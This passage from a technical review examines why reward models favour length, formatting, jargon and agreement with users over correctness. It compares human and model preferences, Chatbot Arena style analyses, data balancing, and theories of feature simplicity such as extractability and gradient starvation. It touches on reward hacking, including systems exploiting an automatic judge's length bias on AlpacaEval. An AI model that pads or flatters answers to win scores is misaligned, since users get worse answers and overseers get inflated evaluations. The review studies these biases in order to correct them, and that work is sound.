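People chose the longer version in 33.7 percent of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 60.1 percent. For jargon, the figures were 20.9 percent and 47.5 percent. The models chose the vaguer version about 61 percent of the time. Miscalibration was above 50 percent for both jargon and vagueness, and averaged 39.4 percent over all five properties.

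Structure was the best-calibrated cue. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5 percent of the time, about as often as people did, and disagreed with the majority in only 12.6 percent of pairs. Two judges who each favoured structure that often would disagree on 19 percent of pairs if their choices were unrelated, so the shared preference explains only part of the agreement. The models' strong preference for structure is therefore not a sign of excess reliance, at least on these prompts. They also chose the sycophantic version somewhat less often than people did.

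The same check gives a worse result for jargon. If the reward models and people had chosen independently, each picking the technical version as often as they did, they would have disagreed on about 49 percent of pairs, and the actual figure was higher. The models' scores evidently gave no useful indication of which technical rewrites people would accept. But with a skew of 47.5 percent, the models were close to indifferent to jargon rather than favouring it, while people disliked it.

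Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each property between the two versions with the choice made. Averaged over the five properties, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. They describe the properties as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but this comparison ignores the opposite signs. On average, people mildly avoided the exaggerated properties and the models favoured them, so the models were not simply amplifying a preference that people had shown on these pairs.

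Both correlations come from rewritten pairs, and the labels in the training data may follow a different pattern. They clearly do for jargon, which the training labels slightly favoured. Technical terms in an ordinary response may be a sign of expertise, but in the rewritten pairs GPT-4o added them to text that didn't need them. A reward model that somewhat favoured jargon would be following its training labels but would still look miscalibrated on the rewritten pairs.

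The length result is harder to explain this way. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that length had about the same correlation with the training labels as with people's choices on the rewritten pairs, where people mostly preferred the shorter version. If so, training on these labels would have done little to make the reward models favour length overall. The preference may instead have come from other cues that accompany length, or from what the underlying language models had learned earlier.

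One reason for caution about length is that the annotators often disagreed. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored agreement as 100 percent when all three annotators made the same choice and 67 percent when one dissented. Random choices between two responses would average 75 percent. The length pairs averaged 71.9 percent (votes for a tie can push the figure below 75), compared with 80.7 percent for structure and 85.7 percent for vagueness. Any reward model would therefore have trouble matching the majority on individual length pairs. The overall human preference for the shorter version is more secure, because the 33.7 percent preference for the longer version is about three standard errors below half.

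The other reason is that the rewriting changed more than length. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes one that mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol. The longer version also has more information and more jargon, and some people may have rejected it for the jargon.

### Do people want longer answers?

Someone who chooses a long answer may want the information in it. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, develop this view by splitting the quality of a response into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which usually grows with length. They measure it by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is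 given the prompt.

Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write the standard responses and to judge the comparisons. A response pasted three times in a row lost to the original more often than it won. Responses full of broad, unrelated details also lost. When no instruction damaged desirability, detailed responses did better than standard ones, which did better than concise ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects the judgement mainly through the information the response carries.

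The pasting test is good evidence against a crude preference for more words. It is weaker evidence that the judge prefers useful information, because any unpredictable text has high entropy, whether or not it is useful. The judge was also a language model, and its choices may not match people's. In an example from Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 chose a long discussion of whether a tweet was offensive, while people chose a much shorter one.

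*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes a similar difference between people and automatic judges. AlpacaEval ranks chat models by having a language model compare their answers. Its designers at first made no correction for length or style because the data they analysed showed similar biases in people. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, AI systems could exploit the judge's biases more than they probably could have exploited human ones. People and automatic judges can therefore agree on ordinary answers but disagree about answers written to rank highly.

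Chatbot Arena offers a much larger record of human choices. Visitors to the site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) estimates the effect of style on these votes by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference).

The style difference for length is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), which LMSYS then normalises. An extra 20 tokens therefore produces a much larger style difference when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. The strength terms account for each model's average quality, so γ measures the additional effect of style. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) repeated the analysis with extra terms for tone and emojis.

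| Feature | γ with length or formatting alone, 2024 | γ with both, 2024 | γ with tone and emojis added, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold type | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

If normalising gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, the latest length figure means that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56 percent of the time when the two models are equally strong. This is close to the 55.7 percent for WebGPT, although the two figures measure slightly different things.

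The coefficient for lists drops by almost three-quarters once the analysis includes length, which suggests that many votes for answers with lists were cast because those answers were longer. Lists matter little here, even though people often chose the structured version of rewritten pairs, because most Chatbot Arena votes compare answers that also differ in many other ways. A small preference for lists therefore decides fewer votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that people notice a property more when it appears in isolation.

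Tone also affected the votes. Answers that a language model classified as very positive beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, while the number of emojis made almost no difference. These votes don't show whether people reward a confident tone, because an answer can be positive without being confident.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found a stronger association between length and preference among users of a different chat application. An answer won 20 percent of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer and 67 percent when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

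Neither platform changed the length of answers experimentally, so an unmeasured property could explain part of the association between length and preference. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. The same problem arises with loading time in Scale AI's data. Users were more likely to choose answers that took longer to load, though hardly anyone would want a slower answer for its own sake. Scale AI suggests that users associate the wait with careful thought, but acknowledges that some unmeasured factor may be responsible.

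In a personal analysis of about 98,000 Chatbot Arena votes, Liu (2026) examined how much of the length effect arises because stronger models write longer answers. The coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 in contests between models with similar overall win rates. Style still predicted the winner slightly better than chance in these contests, mostly through features such as paragraphs and bullet points. This suggests that much of the apparent preference for length is a preference for stronger models. The method may overcorrect, though, because writing longer answers could itself raise a model's win rate.

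People may also prefer a longer answer that is worse. In July 2026 Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, published a check of more than 2 million factual claims made by language models. The models that people preferred were only slightly more likely to be accurate. Arena argues that rewarding style is not wrong in itself, because communicating well is part of a good answer, but warns that a long answer can win votes by seeming comprehensive while adding errors. The label then accurately records what the voter preferred but is a poor guide to correctness, and a reward model trained on it would learn the same mistake.

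The human preference also varies with the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat, and in August 2025 Arena stopped correcting for style by default on its search leaderboard. A reward model's length bonus could therefore be about right for one kind of prompt and excessive for another.

### Balancing the training data by length

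If imbalanced labels cause length bias, removing the imbalance should remove the bias. Singhal and colleagues tested this by grouping training pairs by difference in length, in bins 10 tokens wide. They then discarded pairs until the longer response was preferred as often as the shorter one in each bin. For example, if the preferred response was 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 200, they would drop 100 of the 300. On balanced data, a rule that uses only length is right half the time, and the best length bonus is zero.

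| Dataset | Score–length correlation before | After | Accuracy before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5 | 52.6 |
| Stack | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70 | 61.9 |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80 | 73.1 |

WebGPT provides weaker evidence for the label explanation than Stack does. Its reward model was only 52.6 percent accurate, barely better than chance, and we would not expect a model that has learned almost nothing to track length. On Stack, the reward model lost its correlation with length but still ranked 61.9 percent of pairs correctly, so it had evidently learned something other than length.

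The policy trained with the balanced Stack model also improved. Its answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 for the standard policy and 203 before training. Simulated annotators preferred its answers to the standard policy's 57 percent of the time. If those annotators favour long answers, the true improvement may be larger. On RLCD, balancing shortened the answers only from 94 to 82 tokens, and the annotators preferred the shorter answers 44 percent of the time.

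Accuracy fell on all three datasets. One possible reason is that balancing removes data. Longer winners outnumber shorter ones by 11 percent of the pairs in WebGPT, 19 percent in Stack and 26 percent in RLCD, and balancing removes at least that many. Another is that a model that ignores length lacks a cue that would have helped predict the held-out pairs, if those pairs kept their original imbalance. On WebGPT, however, accuracy fell from 11.5 points above chance to 2.6, a large drop for a modest loss of data. Much of the original WebGPT model's accuracy probably came from length or from other cues that accompany it.

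The main problem for the label explanation is RLCD, where the correlation hardly changed when the imbalance disappeared. Singhal and colleagues suggest that length bias may be harder to eliminate there, and that reward models depend too heavily on a small set of easy pairs that fit the length rule. Some pairs can still be easier to learn than others after the numbers are balanced. Length could also still predict the label for particular kinds of prompt, with longer responses winning on some and shorter ones on others.

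Another possibility is that some of the 0.62 correlation is not bias. Singhal and colleagues balanced the training pairs but measured the correlation on new answers, in which length and content were still correlated. RLCD responses average only 45 tokens, so a few extra words may well add a fact or a useful suggestion. A reward model that had learned to recognise helpful content would then score longer answers higher without using length. Padding RLCD answers with empty phrases would help separate these explanations, since a model that rewards only content should not score the padded answers higher.

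## Which notions of simplicity or availability could explain the choice?

Balancing the RLCD labels did not stop the reward model from tracking length, so part of the bias may come from the way networks learn. The usual suggestion is that length is a simpler cue than quality. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists seven definitions of a simple feature from earlier work and reports that researchers have not settled on one. Paren expects the definitions to agree on most natural features, because each measures, in some way, the information needed to describe a function. But they can give different answers for cues such as hedging and agreement with the user.

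Six notions cover most of the proposals. Two of them, description length and sensitivity, are properties of the rule itself. The other four depend on the network that learns the rule, which for a reward model is a language model that has already learned a great deal from pretraining.

### Description length

The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of a rule is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Preferring the longer response takes about one line of code. Preferring bold type or bullet points takes a search for a few characters, and penalising hedging takes a list of phrases such as "I'm not sure". Rewarding agreement takes a much longer program, because it has to identify the user's beliefs and the claims in the response. Checking whether the answer to an arbitrary question is correct takes an even longer one.

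A rule also has to predict the labels, and the minimum description length principle combines the two requirements. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a trained network as if it picked the rule p with the smallest total

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule costs because its predictions differ from the true probabilities. The first cost arises only once, while the second grows with the data.

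For preference pairs, a label costs 1 bit if nothing helps to predict it. A rule that is right with probability p lowers the cost to

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

On WebGPT, where the longer response wins 55.7 percent of the time, a length rule saves 0.0094 bits a pair. Suppose a quality rule is right 65 percent of the time, which saves 0.0659 bits a pair, but takes 2,000 more bits to describe. It saves 0.0565 bits a pair more than the length rule, so it needs about 35,000 pairs to make up for its longer description. With fewer pairs, the length rule gives the smaller total. The 2,000 bits are invented, and the threshold rises in proportion to them, so a difference of 20,000 bits would require about 350,000 pairs.

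By the same arithmetic, a rule based on length alone saves so few bits per pair that, if it takes 50 bits to describe, it needs about 5,300 pairs to save that many. With enough data, the formula always selects the best predictor, however complex, so excess reliance on length should disappear as datasets grow. A model trained on 26 million pairs, like the best of the Skywork reward models, should rely on length only where it adds information that the model's estimate of quality misses.

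The length rule may well add some information to the quality rule. If their errors are unrelated, using both saves another 0.0086 bits a pair, which offsets the 50 bits needed to describe the length rule after about 5,800 pairs. Marty and colleagues compare only rules that use separate cues, and acknowledge that real networks blend cues and shift gradually from one to another. They also point out that more data can lead a network away from the intended rule if a complicated but unreliable cue predicts the training labels even better. In preference data, one such cue might be the identity of the language model that wrote each response.

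The main difficulty with description length is that it depends on the choice of programming language. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and, as Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) note in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, well defined only in the asymptotic limit. Changing the language can add or remove a fixed number of bits, and a few thousand bits are enough to reverse the example above. For a pretrained network, a suitable language would have a built-in function for every concept the network already represents, so "The response agrees with the user" might be a single short instruction. Marty and colleagues make a similar point when they suggest that pretraining reduces the penalty on complex rules before fine-tuning begins.

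### Extractability

Extractability makes this dependence on the pretrained model measurable. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have a model's internal representations of some texts, but only Alice has the labels, which could record whether each text contains a hedge. Alice sends Bob the labels in as few bits as possible:

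1. She sends a first small block of labels without any compression.
2. She and Bob each train the same small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels sent so far from the representations.
3. She uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels.

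With K possible labels and a first block of t₁ examples, the total is

t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks).

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels and the first block has 100. For one cue, the probe gives every correct label a probability of 95 percent after seeing the first block, and the code takes 167 bits in total. For another cue, the probe gives 70 percent until it has seen 500 labels and 95 percent after that, and the code takes 343 bits. The second cue is about half as extractable, even though both probes end up giving correct labels the same probability.

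Voita and Titov show why accuracy alone can mislead. They trained probes on ELMo, an early pretrained language model, to recover either parts of speech or tags they had assigned to words at random. From the bottom layer, the probe recovered the random tags with 96.3 percent accuracy and the real ones with 93.7 percent. But sending the random tags took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones, because the probe had to memorise the random tags word by word.

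Cruz and colleagues compare two cues by dividing the proxy's code length by the target's. A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract. Bold type, lists and common hedges have characteristic tokens, so their codes are probably short. Agreement with the user may also have a short code, since predicting a conversation often depends on knowing who holds which view.

Length can be computed with a one-line program, but it may not be easy to extract. Among the tasks of Cruz and colleagues, one of the hardest targets to extract was based on a count of the spaces in the prompt, which is also trivial to program. How easily correctness can be extracted should depend heavily on the base model and the question. A model that can solve a problem may represent whether a given solution is right, while a weaker model may not. Extractability therefore predicts that two reward models trained on the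 same labels can adopt different cues if their base models differ, whereas description length in an ordinary programming language makes the same prediction for both.

### Linear decodability

Linear decodability is a stricter test, because the probe may only take a weighted sum of the activations. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, freeze an image network, pass the activations h of one layer to a single linear layer, and measure how often its most probable class is right, with

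P(class k) proportional to exp(w_k · h + b_k).

They propose that, of two equally predictive cues, a network will favour the one that was easier to decode in this way before training.

The idea suits reward models because their score is a linear readout of the language model's activations h, r = w · h + b. For a pair of responses A and B, b cancels and the reward gap is w · (h_A − h_B). If some direction in the activations already tracks a cue, training can make the reward depend on that cue by turning w towards that direction, without changing the underlying language model.

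Length may be readily available to some reward models. Models like GPT-2 add a position vector to each token's embedding, and reward models usually read the score from the last token, whose position gives the combined length of prompt and response. Both responses in a pair share the same prompt, so the difference between their last positions is the difference in response length. Newer models such as Llama encode the distances between tokens instead, so they may have to compute the length.

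Agreement with the user is harder, because it depends on how the prompt and the response relate. Let u be +1 if the user supports a proposal and −1 if not, and let s be the same for the response. Agreement is the product u × s. A score that is linear in u and s has the form a × u + c × s. When two responses to the same user are compared, a × u cancels, so the same side of the argument scores higher whatever the user thinks. If users are evenly split, the response that agrees with the user scores higher no more often than chance.

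Hermann and Lampinen used a relation of this kind, the exclusive-or of several inputs, as the difficult feature in one of their datasets. A nonlinear probe can compute the product of u and s, so agreement could have a short code and still be impossible to decode linearly. Linear decodability predicts that a reward model will readily adopt agreement only if the pretrained model has already computed it and represents it along its own direction. The same applies to correctness, which depends on how the response fits the question.

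### Amplitude and nesting

Hermann and colleagues treat availability as something an experimenter can set. They begin with the value z of a cue and convert it into part of the network's input,

e = α × w × z,

where w is a random direction of length 1 and α is the cue's amplitude. Doubling α makes the same change in the cue move the input twice as far. The experimenters can also bury the cue by passing e through several layers of a random network, and they call the number of layers its nesting. A cue with a nesting of zero is explicit, while a deeply nested one requires the network to undo several transformations.

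In their images, an object's amplitude corresponds to how many pixels it covers. The closest equivalent in text is probably the number of tokens that carry a cue or, better, how far the cue moves the model's internal representation. Extra length and heavy formatting involve much of a response, whereas a hedge can be seven words long and an error a single word. Errors are probably also the most deeply nested of these cues, since detecting them requires processing what the response means.

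Hermann and colleagues analysed how amplitude trades off against predictivity in very wide two-layer networks, using the neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. They converted each cue's predictivity ρ into a signal strength μ, the point on a standard bell curve with a share ρ of the area to its left. In a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the cue with the larger product of amplitude and signal strength, α × μ, has more influence. In a network with linear units, amplitude does not bias the network towards either cue.

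A cue that is right 55.7 percent of the time has a μ of 0.143, and one that is right 65 percent of the time has a μ of 0.385. By this formula, length would need about 2.7 times the amplitude of quality to have more influence. The theorem gives little indication of how large the bias would be, because the difference in influence first appears in the ninth derivative of the quantity that Hermann and colleagues use to measure it. The proof also approximates the ReLU kernel and assumes that the examples of each class are tightly clustered.

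Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object to the assumption of tight clusters because real examples are more spread out. They split what a network has to learn into independent patterns, the eigenvectors of the kernel. For a very wide network trained with squared error, the remaining error in pattern i after time t is

error(t) = error(0) × e^(−ηλ_i t),

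where η is the learning rate and λ_i is the pattern's eigenvalue. If one pattern has four times the eigenvalue of another, the second still has 56 percent of its error when the first is down to 10 percent. Lim and colleagues define a cue's availability by how closely it aligns with the patterns that have the largest eigenvalues.

In the linear networks they analyse, patterns shared by more of the training examples have larger eigenvalues. If examples within a cluster vary, these patterns also keep more influence over the output after training. A linear network can therefore favour a shortcut because it is common, even though Hermann and colleagues found no bias towards a cue that was merely larger.

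For reward models, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, derive a formula for how strongly each pair affects the score layer:

size of gradient = sigmoid(−d) × ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖,

where d is the current reward gap and the second factor is the distance between the two representations. If a correct program and a copy with one logical error have almost the same representation, the pair produces only a weak update, even if the model ranks it wrongly.

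The effect on the pair's own score gap is even more uneven. An update moves w along the difference between the two representations, so the gap grows by

η × sigmoid(−d) × ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖².

A pair whose responses are ten times farther apart therefore gains a hundred times as much from one step. This would favour length if length accounts for much of the distance. But the distance includes every difference between the responses, and some large differences are legitimate. Xie and colleagues give the example of a refusal and a harmful answer.

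### Sensitivity to small edits

The sensitivity of a function measures how much its output changes when someone alters a small part of the input. For a string x of n bits, Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use

s(x, f) = ¼ × Σ |f(x) − f(x with bit i flipped)|²,

where the sum runs over all n bits, and then average over all strings. If outputs are +1 or −1, s is the number of single flips that change the answer.

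| Function | Output | Average sensitivity | Value for 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | Whether the number of ones is even | n | 100 |
| MAJORITY | Whether more than half the bits are ones | grows as √n | about 8 |
| FIRST | The first bit | 1 | 1 |
| MEAN | The average of the bits | 1/n | 0.01 |

PARITY has a very short program, but transformers have persistent trouble learning it. Hahn and Rofin prove that when a transformer computes a highly sensitive function of long inputs, tiny changes to its weights usually produce a much less sensitive function. Training is therefore unlikely to find and keep the right weights. So description length and sensitivity give opposite predictions for PARITY.

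*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialised transformers favour low sensitivity. Its results predict that FIRST should be effectively unlearnable, but in practice transformers learn it at ordinary input lengths. Transformers can therefore learn a rule that depends on one decisive part of a text, though low sensitivity gives no reason for them to favour it over a rule like MEAN.

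To apply the idea to language, Hahn and colleagues replace bit flips with plausible changes of wording. They divide a text x into blocks P₁ to P_k, let a language model rewrite one block at a time, and choose the division that makes the total change largest:

block sensitivity = max Σ Var(f(X) | X matches x outside P_i).

In one example, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the other adjectives make the reviewer's opinion clear, and replacing "gorgeous" with plausible alternatives never changes the predicted sentiment. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the alternatives to "funny" include both praise and criticism, and the predicted sentiment has a variance of 0.58.

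A length rule has zero sensitivity under their procedure because every replacement has as many tokens as the original. That is partly an artefact, but even if edits could add words, one extra word would lengthen a 200-word response by only half a percent. Formatting that recurs throughout a response is similarly robust to small edits. A hedge behaves more like FIRST, since one short phrase can change the whole judgement, so a bias towards low sensitivity would not favour a penalty for hedging. Correctness can be even more sensitive. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the explanation of Schrödinger's cat wrong, and a ten-step proof has at least ten places where a small change could spoil it. The sensitivity of agreement with the user depends on the text. If a response argues for the user's view in every paragraph, no single edit will hide the agreement, but a bare "yes" is easy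 to reverse.

These predictions apply to functions of the text, but a pretrained model may turn a sensitive function of the text into an easy function of its representations. Hahn and colleagues suggest this is one reason pretraining succeeds.

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, argue that average sensitivity also describes real language models poorly. In 256-token texts, they found that only 5 to 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence on the output of GPT-2, RoBERTa or Gemma. A standard theorem about average sensitivity allows up to 1,024. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because at most ten tokens can each have a tenth of the total. Their finding that the first and last tokens consistently had the most influence is more useful here, because a hedge often comes at the start of a response. They propose instead measuring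 how stable the output is when noise affects every part of the input at once.

### Learning speed and gradient starvation

The simplest cue may be the one that a network learns first. Learning speed matters for reward models because developers usually make only one pass through the data, which may not be enough for the model to learn slower cues. Learning speed also overlaps with extractability. As *What they do when in doubt* (2020) points out, a code that sends labels in small blocks is shorter when the learner finds the regularity quickly. But that code measures how fast a probe learns one cue on its own, whereas during training several cues compete to explain the same labels.

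The Bradley–Terry loss gives a rough formula for the initial speed. Suppose a reward model begins by scoring all responses equally, and the cue has amplitude a in the representation. In a fraction f of pairs, only one response has the cue, and the label favours that response with probability ρ. The bonus for the cue then grows at a rate proportional to

a² × f × (2ρ − 1).

Almost every pair differs in length, so f is close to 1, but on WebGPT 2ρ − 1 is only 0.114. For a quality cue that is right 65 percent of the time, 2ρ − 1 is 0.30, so with equal amplitudes the model would learn quality 2.6 times as fast. Length would need 1.6 times the amplitude of quality to be learned first, and 2.7 times to have more influence under the kernel formula of Hermann and colleagues. If both idealised results held and the amplitude ratio lay between these values, a reward model could learn length first and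 still come to rely more on quality. A hedge or an agreement with the user may be a strong clue where it occurs, but the model will learn it slowly if few pairs contain it.

The cue that a network learns first can also slow down the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, after finding that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a formal definition for very wide networks. Each feature i has a strength s_i in the training data, and the trained network has a final response z_i* to it. Feature i starves feature j if

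dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0,

meaning that making the first feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the second. They prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap in the training examples.

In one illustration, points from two classes form interlocking curves. When no straight line can separate the classes, the network uses both coordinates. After a slight shift makes a straight line sufficient, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and several standard forms of regularisation did not change this.

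In a reward model, the Bradley–Terry loss can have a similar effect. The loss scales the gradient for every cue in a pair by sigmoid(−m), where m is the margin by which the model favours the preferred response. If length alone produces a margin of 2, this weight falls from 0.50 at zero margin to 0.12, and the model learns little about quality from that pair. But a cue that is right 55.7 percent of the time warrants a margin of only 0.23, which leaves a weight of 0.44.

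| Length bonus | Weight where the longer response won | Weight where the shorter response won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The last column shows another limit on starvation. A length bonus makes the model misrank pairs in which the shorter response won, so those pairs gain weight. They make up 44.3 percent of WebGPT pairs, and even a bonus of 2 lowers the average weight only from 0.50 to 0.46.

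Label errors make the effect more serious, because the pairs that gain weight are also the least reliable. Suppose again that the longer response is truly better in 70 percent of pairs, and that a quarter of the labels are wrong at random. The net pull towards quality is the weight of the pairs in which quality predicts the label, minus the weight of those in which it does not. With no length bonus, the pull is 0.25 per pair. It falls to 0.21 at a bonus of 0.41, which fits these labels best when length is the only feature, and to 0.10 at a bonus of 2.

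Starvation is therefore weak unless the model already relies too heavily on length, and it does not explain how a length bonus of 2 would arise when the WebGPT labels push that bonus back down. But the bonus could be small on average and large for some pairs. If it grows in proportion to the difference in length, an average bonus of 0.23 becomes 2.3 for a pair with ten times the average difference. If the longer response won, the model will learn little else from that pair.

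Pezeshki and colleagues propose preventing starvation by penalising large outputs, so that no single cue can create a wide margin. Lim and colleagues show theoretically that, with squared error, a network can still favour a shortcut under such a penalty, so large margins are not the only reason networks prefer shortcuts.

### Where the notions part

A bias towards lists or bold type does little to identify the right notion, because under all six, a common, repeated formatting pattern is likely to be easier to adopt than correctness. Hedging is more informative, because a penalty for a single short phrase fits description length and extractability, but a preference for low sensitivity would not produce it. A bias towards agreeing with the user distinguishes description length in an ordinary programming language from extractability, provided that the base model already represents opinions.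 It could also distinguish extractability from linear decodability, if the model represents the user's view and the view in the response but not whether they match.

The notions also differ in what should change a bias. The two-part formula predicts that more data should reduce excess reliance on length even if the base model stays the same. Extractability and linear decodability predict that changing the base model can change which cue the reward model relies on, even with the same data. Learning speed predicts that the number of pairs containing the cue and the length of training also matter.

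The entries below are deduced from the definitions, not measured. "Easy" means that the notion favours adopting the cue, regardless of how well the cue predicts the labels. For hedging, the cue lowers the reward.

| Notion | Length | Bold and lists | Hedging | Agreement with the user | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description length, ordinary programming language | Very easy | Very easy | Easy | Hard | Very hard |
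| Extractability | Uncertain, since counting can take many bits | Easy | Easy | Easy if the base model tracks opinions | Depends on the question and base model |
| Linear decodability | Easy if the activations encode position directly | Easy | Probably easy | Easy only if the relation has its own direction | Easy only if the base model already represents it |
| Amplitude and nesting | Easy if length moves the representation far | Easy when formatting is heavy | Mixed: few words, but little nesting | Mixed: may fill the response, but more nested | Hard when the error is small |
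| Low sensitivity | Very easy | Easy when repeated | Not favoured | Easy if the whole response takes the user's side | Hard when one word decides it |
| Learning speed | Helped by differing in almost every pair | Fast if common | Slow if rare | Slow if few prompts state an opinion | Slow if correct and incorrect responses look alike |

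## Which notion predicts the adopted cue in controlled experiments?

In experiments with pretrained language models, extractability has predicted fairly well which cue a model adopts. Experiments on small networks without pretraining are evidence against description length in an ordinary programming language as a predictor, but they often support several of the other notions. A network usually learns a cue quickly if the cue takes few bits to extract, so a single result can fit both notions.

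### Grammar against surface cues

Lovering and colleagues wanted to explain why BERT, after fine-tuning on MNLI, relied on word overlap when its representations contained a better cue. The fine-tuned model treated "the judge followed the lawyer" as a consequence of "the lawyer followed the judge" because the two sentences share all their words. In the training data, 90 percent of the pairs with such an overlap had that label. The better cue was who did what to whom, which other researchers had recovered from BERT's representations with more than 90 percent accuracy.

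To find out why, they built 20 tasks in which a model had to recognise grammatical sentences. The target cue was one of three rules of English grammar, and the proxy was a surface property such as length, tense or the presence of a certain word. In one task, the proxy was a negation. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has both cues, while "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" contains a negation but breaks the rule. Each training set had about 2,000 sentences.

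For each task, Lovering and colleagues computed the ratio of the proxy's code length to the target's and correlated it with the model's average F-score, a measure of accuracy that counts both false alarms and misses. They averaged the F-score over all the training sets, in which the share of proxy-only examples ranged from none to half.

| Model | Correlation with the ratio | With the target's code length alone | With the proxy's code length alone |
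|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | −0.72 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | −0.26 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | −0.56 | 0.55 |
| T5 | 0.57 | −0.91 | 0.04 |
| LSTM with fixed word vectors | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

The ratio predicts behaviour well in the four pretrained models. When the target was easier to extract than the proxy, the models used the target even if the training set contained no proxy-only examples, so nothing in the labels favoured the target. The T5 row fits the theory less well, because the target's code length predicts the result much better than the ratio does, and the proxy's code length hardly matters. For T5, the finding may be little more than that hard grammar rules are hard to learn. The 20 tasks also share only three rules, so they provide less independent evidence than 20 unrelated tasks would.

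Some of the tasks used sentence length as the proxy, so they are directly relevant to reward models. The table gives the code lengths in bits.

| Grammar rule | BERT, length | BERT, grammar | T5, length | T5, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When a verb can lack its object | 28 | 443 | 103 | 537 |
| The same rule, harder sentences | 42 | 421 | 98 | 493 |
| Where words like "ever" can appear | 78 | 300 | 297 | 273 |
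| Subject and verb agree | 94 | 183 | 103 | 197 |

For BERT, length took between a sixteenth and a half as many bits as the grammar rule. This partly answers the worry that counting might be hard to extract, at least for short sentences. T5 generally needed more bits for length than BERT did, and in one task length was slightly harder than grammar. The difference could arise because T5, like Llama, encodes distances between tokens instead of absolute positions. But T5 also needed more bits than BERT for some cues that depend on a single word.

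The grammar tasks can't separate extractability from description length in ordinary code, since checking grammar takes a much longer program than searching for a word. A simpler experiment does better. Lovering and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of the number 2 as the proxy. When the target was the presence of the number 1, one proxy-only example in a thousand was enough to eliminate all errors. When the target was whether the first and last numbers match, the LSTM failed even with a large share of such examples. Both targets take only a few characters of code, but their measured code lengths were about 290 bits and 398,000 bits. (The larger figure is nearly twice what the labels would take with no compression, because the LSTM overfitted the early blocks.)

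Lovering and colleagues measured extractability by letting training change the whole network, rather than by fitting a small probe to frozen representations. Their measure is therefore close to the speed at which a model learns one cue in isolation, and their results can't distinguish extractability from learning speed. They also don't test linear decodability. They stress that they found a correlation and have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a cue.

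An experiment that changes only the pretraining comes closer to a causal test. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) pretrained RoBERTa from scratch on between 1 million and 1 billion words, then fine-tuned the models on labels that either a grammatical or a surface cue could explain. It compared them with the standard RoBERTa, which had seen far more text. A preference for grammatical cues emerged only as the amount of pretraining grew. The length of an ordinary program for each cue doesn't depend on pretraining, so it can't explain the change. But more pretraining changes many things besides extractability.

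### When a reward replaces the labels

Lovering and colleagues' classifiers learned from labels, as a reward model does. Cruz and colleagues tested whether the same pattern holds for a policy, which learns from scores. They took a GPT-2 model already tuned on film reviews and trained it further with PPO. Each prompt was a short prefix containing the cues, followed by the first 16 tokens of a review, and the policy wrote 48 more tokens. A separate classifier scored how positive the text was. A scripted rule used that score as the reward if the target cue was present and reversed its sign if the cue was absent.

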